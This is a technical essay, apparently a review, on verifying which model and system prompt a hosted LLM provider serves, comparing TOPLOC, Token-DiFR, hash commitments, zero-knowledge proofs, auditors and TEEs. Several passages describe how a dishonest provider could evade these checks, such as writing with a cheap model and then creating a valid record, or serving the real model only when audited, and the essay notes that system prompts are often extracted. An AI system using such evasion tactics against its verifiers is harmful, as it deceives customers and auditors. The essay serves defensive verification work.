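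The main obstacle is getting the data. In 2024, OpenAI's API returned only the most probable tokens, but users could add a bias β to chosen tokens to push them to the top. If v is the most probable token without any bias, the original log-probability of a biased token i is

log p(i) = log p′(i) − β − log p′(v) + log p(v)

where p′ is the probability with the bias applied. With five tokens returned per call, four of them biased, a full output over 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the whole subspace would cost $512, or $2,724 if the API randomly switched between slightly different outputs, as OpenAI's did.

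Several large providers then removed or restricted the bias setting, according to Cai and colleagues. In March 2025, none of the 11 providers they surveyed returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 tokens, three others for the top five, and two for a single token. Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Twenty values are far too few for this test, because a 4,096-dimensional subspace can nearly always fit them, whichever model they came from.

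*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a second regularity of this kind. Modern models normalise h just before multiplying it by the output matrix, which confines the possible logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. This signature also doesn't depend on the input, and it still identified the right model when the researchers altered the outputs to fit another model's subspace. However, it also requires log-probabilities, so the same restrictions limit its use.

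### Recomputing the response

If the provider discloses the full input and the verifier has the weights, the verifier can rerun the model and compare the results. The verifier can't expect an exact match, because small rounding differences on GPUs can change a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one input at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs. Recomputation methods therefore have to tolerate rounding errors while still detecting real changes.

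Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this by comparing the largest numbers inside the model, which rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens it generates, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and their positions, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. This record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the last layer's complete output in Llama-3.1-8B.

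The verifier then feeds the input and the response into a trusted copy of the model. Because the tokens are known, the model can process them in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. The verifier finds the 128 largest values again and compares them with the record. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A response fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

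In tests across different graphics cards and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs in which the verifier used a different model from the provider had at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, so the result may not carry over to new hardware. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

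TOPLOC is practical for regular use because it adds only about 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token for the provider. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check text generated on untrusted contributors' computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation, and random spot checks could reduce the work further because contributors didn't know which responses the project would check.

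TOPLOC shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write the response with a cheap model and then run the advertised model over it once to create a valid record. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of tokens as well. At temperature T, common software picks the token with the highest value of

score(i) = logit(i) + T × noise(i)

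where a random seed determines the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise and should almost always pick the same token. When they don't, the verifier records how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's own top score. Suppose "Paris" scores 2.3 and "The" scores 1.8 in the verifier's run. If the provider returned "Paris", the gap is 0, and if it returned "The", the gap is 0.5. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages them over many tokens.

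Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, fell to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, but the provider has to accept seeds from users and use a known sampling procedure. At temperature 0 the sampling noise disappears, so anyone can run the check today on an open model. A dishonest provider could respond by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

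Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal vectors and needs no shared seed. It detected 4-bit copies within two tokens, using 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

Even with matching prompts and seeds, someone has to decide which differences to allow. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision with Hugging Face's software, the average gap from the reference was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. They left those runs out of their main results.

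### If one sentence is missing

All of these methods require the complete input. Attention carries information from the system prompt to every later position, so a verifier who leaves out a sentence of that prompt computes different vectors for the whole response.

Ong and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that the verifier's copy didn't receive. With the shortest, "Always praise tacos," at least 67 of the 128 exponents differed, well above the limit of 38. A prompt telling the model not to discuss homelessness or poverty gave at least 74 mismatches, and a longer one advertising a vitamin supplement gave at least 95. So three words the verifier doesn't know about are enough to make an honest provider fail. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller edits to a prompt are harder to detect, so replacing one word in a prompt of several thousand might not cause a failure.

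Karvonen and colleagues didn't run a controlled test of a missing prompt, but the earlier "ANSWER:" example can be used to illustrate the effect on Token-DiFR. Suppose that, without the instruction, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "ANSWER:" a probability of 1 in 10,000. At temperature 0, the gap between their raw logits is log(0.8/0.0001), or about 9. Before any cap, that one token adds 0.30 to the average gap in a 30-token response, about six times the average for a 4-bit copy.

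Karvonen and colleagues' audit of commercial services shows a milder version of the same problem. They sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq scored close to the unmodified model, and Silicon Flow, which advertised an 8-bit copy, scored close to one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which they think explains much of the difference. They didn't rerun the test with the older template to see how much of the difference remained.

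Once the provider has disclosed its prompt, this sensitivity helps the verifier check that the provider used it, which the published text alone does not allow. If the recomputation succeeds with the disclosed text, the verifier has good evidence that the provider used that text, or something very close to it, with the advertised weights.

### Why providers keep prompts secret

Disclosing the full prompt would therefore settle many disputes about open models, but most companies won't do it. Lin and colleagues report that developers argue secrecy protects their design work and makes the instructions harder to override. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* describes system prompts as a "secret sauce" that companies usually guard closely. A complete prompt may also contain personal details from the user's earlier chats, which a company could show to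 that user but has good reason not to publish.

Secrecy offers limited protection against attackers and competitors, because people often extract system prompts, as the collection by Patsakis and colleagues shows. Anthropic also publishes instructions that would seem useful to someone trying to get around them. The Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, tells the model to refuse song lyrics even if a user pastes them in line by line and claims to have written them. Anthropic evidently considers the risk of revealing this acceptable. Openness may also have commercial value, since ITPro reports that experts saw Anthropic's 2024 decision to publish its prompts as a way to gain an edge over OpenAI.

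But Anthropic still withholds the tool and search instructions, which may involve more of the design work. Its example is a good argument for publishing general rules of behaviour, but a weaker one for publishing everything. A provider could give a verifier some assurance about the rest of the prompt without making it public.

### Committing to a prompt

The kind of hash function that Chain & Hash uses to assign answers can also commit a provider to a prompt, because nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the text or find another text with the same hash. To commit to a system prompt s, the provider publishes

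c = hash(r, s)

where r is a long random number that it keeps secret. Without r, anyone could test guesses such as "You are a helpful assistant." and see whether the hash matched. If the provider later reveals r and s, the verifier recalculates the hash and confirms that the prompt is the one the provider committed to.

A verifier who has only the prompt's hash can't recompute the vectors for the response, because that requires the prompt's tokens, which the hash doesn't reveal. The hash also doesn't prove that the provider used the prompt. A provider could publish the hash of a harmless prompt and run the model with a different one.

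A single hash of the whole input would change with every new date or user, so a provider could instead commit to each block separately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one and lets its owner reveal one entry without exposing the others. With a Merkle tree, a provider could, for example, reveal its safety rules while keeping its tool instructions secret.

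The provider also has to commit before it sees the verifier's question. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) makes this point about model substitution. A provider that commits afterwards can serve one model to ordinary users and answer the audit with another, and it could swap system prompts in the same way.

In principle, cryptography can also connect the commitment to the response. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove that a response came from a committed configuration, including hidden prompts, without revealing the prompts or weights. Such proofs have required a great deal of computation. Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token response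 from a 13-billion-parameter model.

*Sable* (2026) presents another proof system, currently for models with public weights. The customer must receive the full token sequence, including any system prompt, and the customer's software rejects a proof that covers hidden text. So a cryptographic proof doesn't automatically let a provider keep its prompt secret.

### Auditors and sealed hardware

A trusted auditor can fill the gap more simply. The provider gives the auditor r and s in confidence, along with the weights if the model is closed. The auditor checks the hash, reruns a sample of responses with TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, and publishes only the result. The auditor can also read the prompt and judge whether it is a legitimate configuration, which can't be determined from the hash. If the prompt instructs the model to imitate a cheaper one, the auditor can report that without quoting the prompt.

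The provider shouldn't be able to recognise the auditor's questions in advance. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the auditor pose as an ordinary user and ask for evidence immediately after receiving the response. The provider has already sent a commitment to its logits along with the response, so it can't switch to a better model for the audit. The required log is about 1 kilobyte per token. The scheme commits the provider to a model, and the same procedure could include a commitment to the system prompt.

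Customers who don't want to rely on an auditor could rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that protects the data and software inside it from the machine's operator. The chip can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, with hashes of what is running there. If the attestation covers the weights, the software and the system prompt, a customer can compare the prompt's hash with the provider's commitment before sending a question. This confirms that the committed prompt is in use without revealing it to the customer.

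Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the strongest protection against substitution, and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support them. They measured the slowdown by running Llama-3-8B on one H100 graphics card. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced throughput by about 3% and made the first token take 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%. Commercial services usually handle many requests at once, so the 3% figure is more relevant to them. However, a test of one small model on one card doesn't show how much a TEE would slow a large model running on dozens.

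TEEs shift the customer's trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. Providers have to adopt them, and customers need software they can inspect and a reliable source for the correct hashes. If a request passes through an ordinary server first, that server can add system prompt instructions before the text reaches the sealed area, and the attestation will still look correct. To prevent this, the customer's software would need to encrypt the request so that only the sealed area can read it.

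An attestation also doesn't reveal the prompt's text to the customer, who therefore can't use it to explain an odd answer or a difference from a reference copy. An auditor could read the prompt once and vouch for its hash. Alternatively, the provider could run a program inside the sealed area to compare responses under the real prompt with responses under a neutral one, and release only the result.

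| What the provider gives | What it can establish | Main cost | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint with no added prompt | How the API's model behaves on a known input | Ordinary query fees | That nothing is added, and that the app uses the same model |
| Published prompt | Whether the known text explains a difference | Exposes some design work | That the text is complete and in use |
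| Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Whether the output matrix is the same, under any prompt | Roughly $500 to $2,700 per model at 2024 prices | That the other layers are unchanged |
| Full input and TOPLOC records | That the advertised model processed this input and response | 8 bytes per token and a rerun | That the same model chose the tokens |
| Full input and random seeds | That the model, prompt and sampling settings are as stated | A rerun of some 300 to 5,000 tokens | That the provider treats other requests the same way |
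| Hash of the prompt | That a prompt revealed later is the committed one | Almost nothing | That the provider actually uses it |
| Hash, with the prompt shown to an auditor | The same as a rerun, without publishing the prompt | The auditor's time and access to the weights | The auditor |
| TEE attestation that covers the prompt | That the committed weights and prompt are in use | About 3% of output under load, in one small test | The chip maker, and that no text is added outside the TEE |
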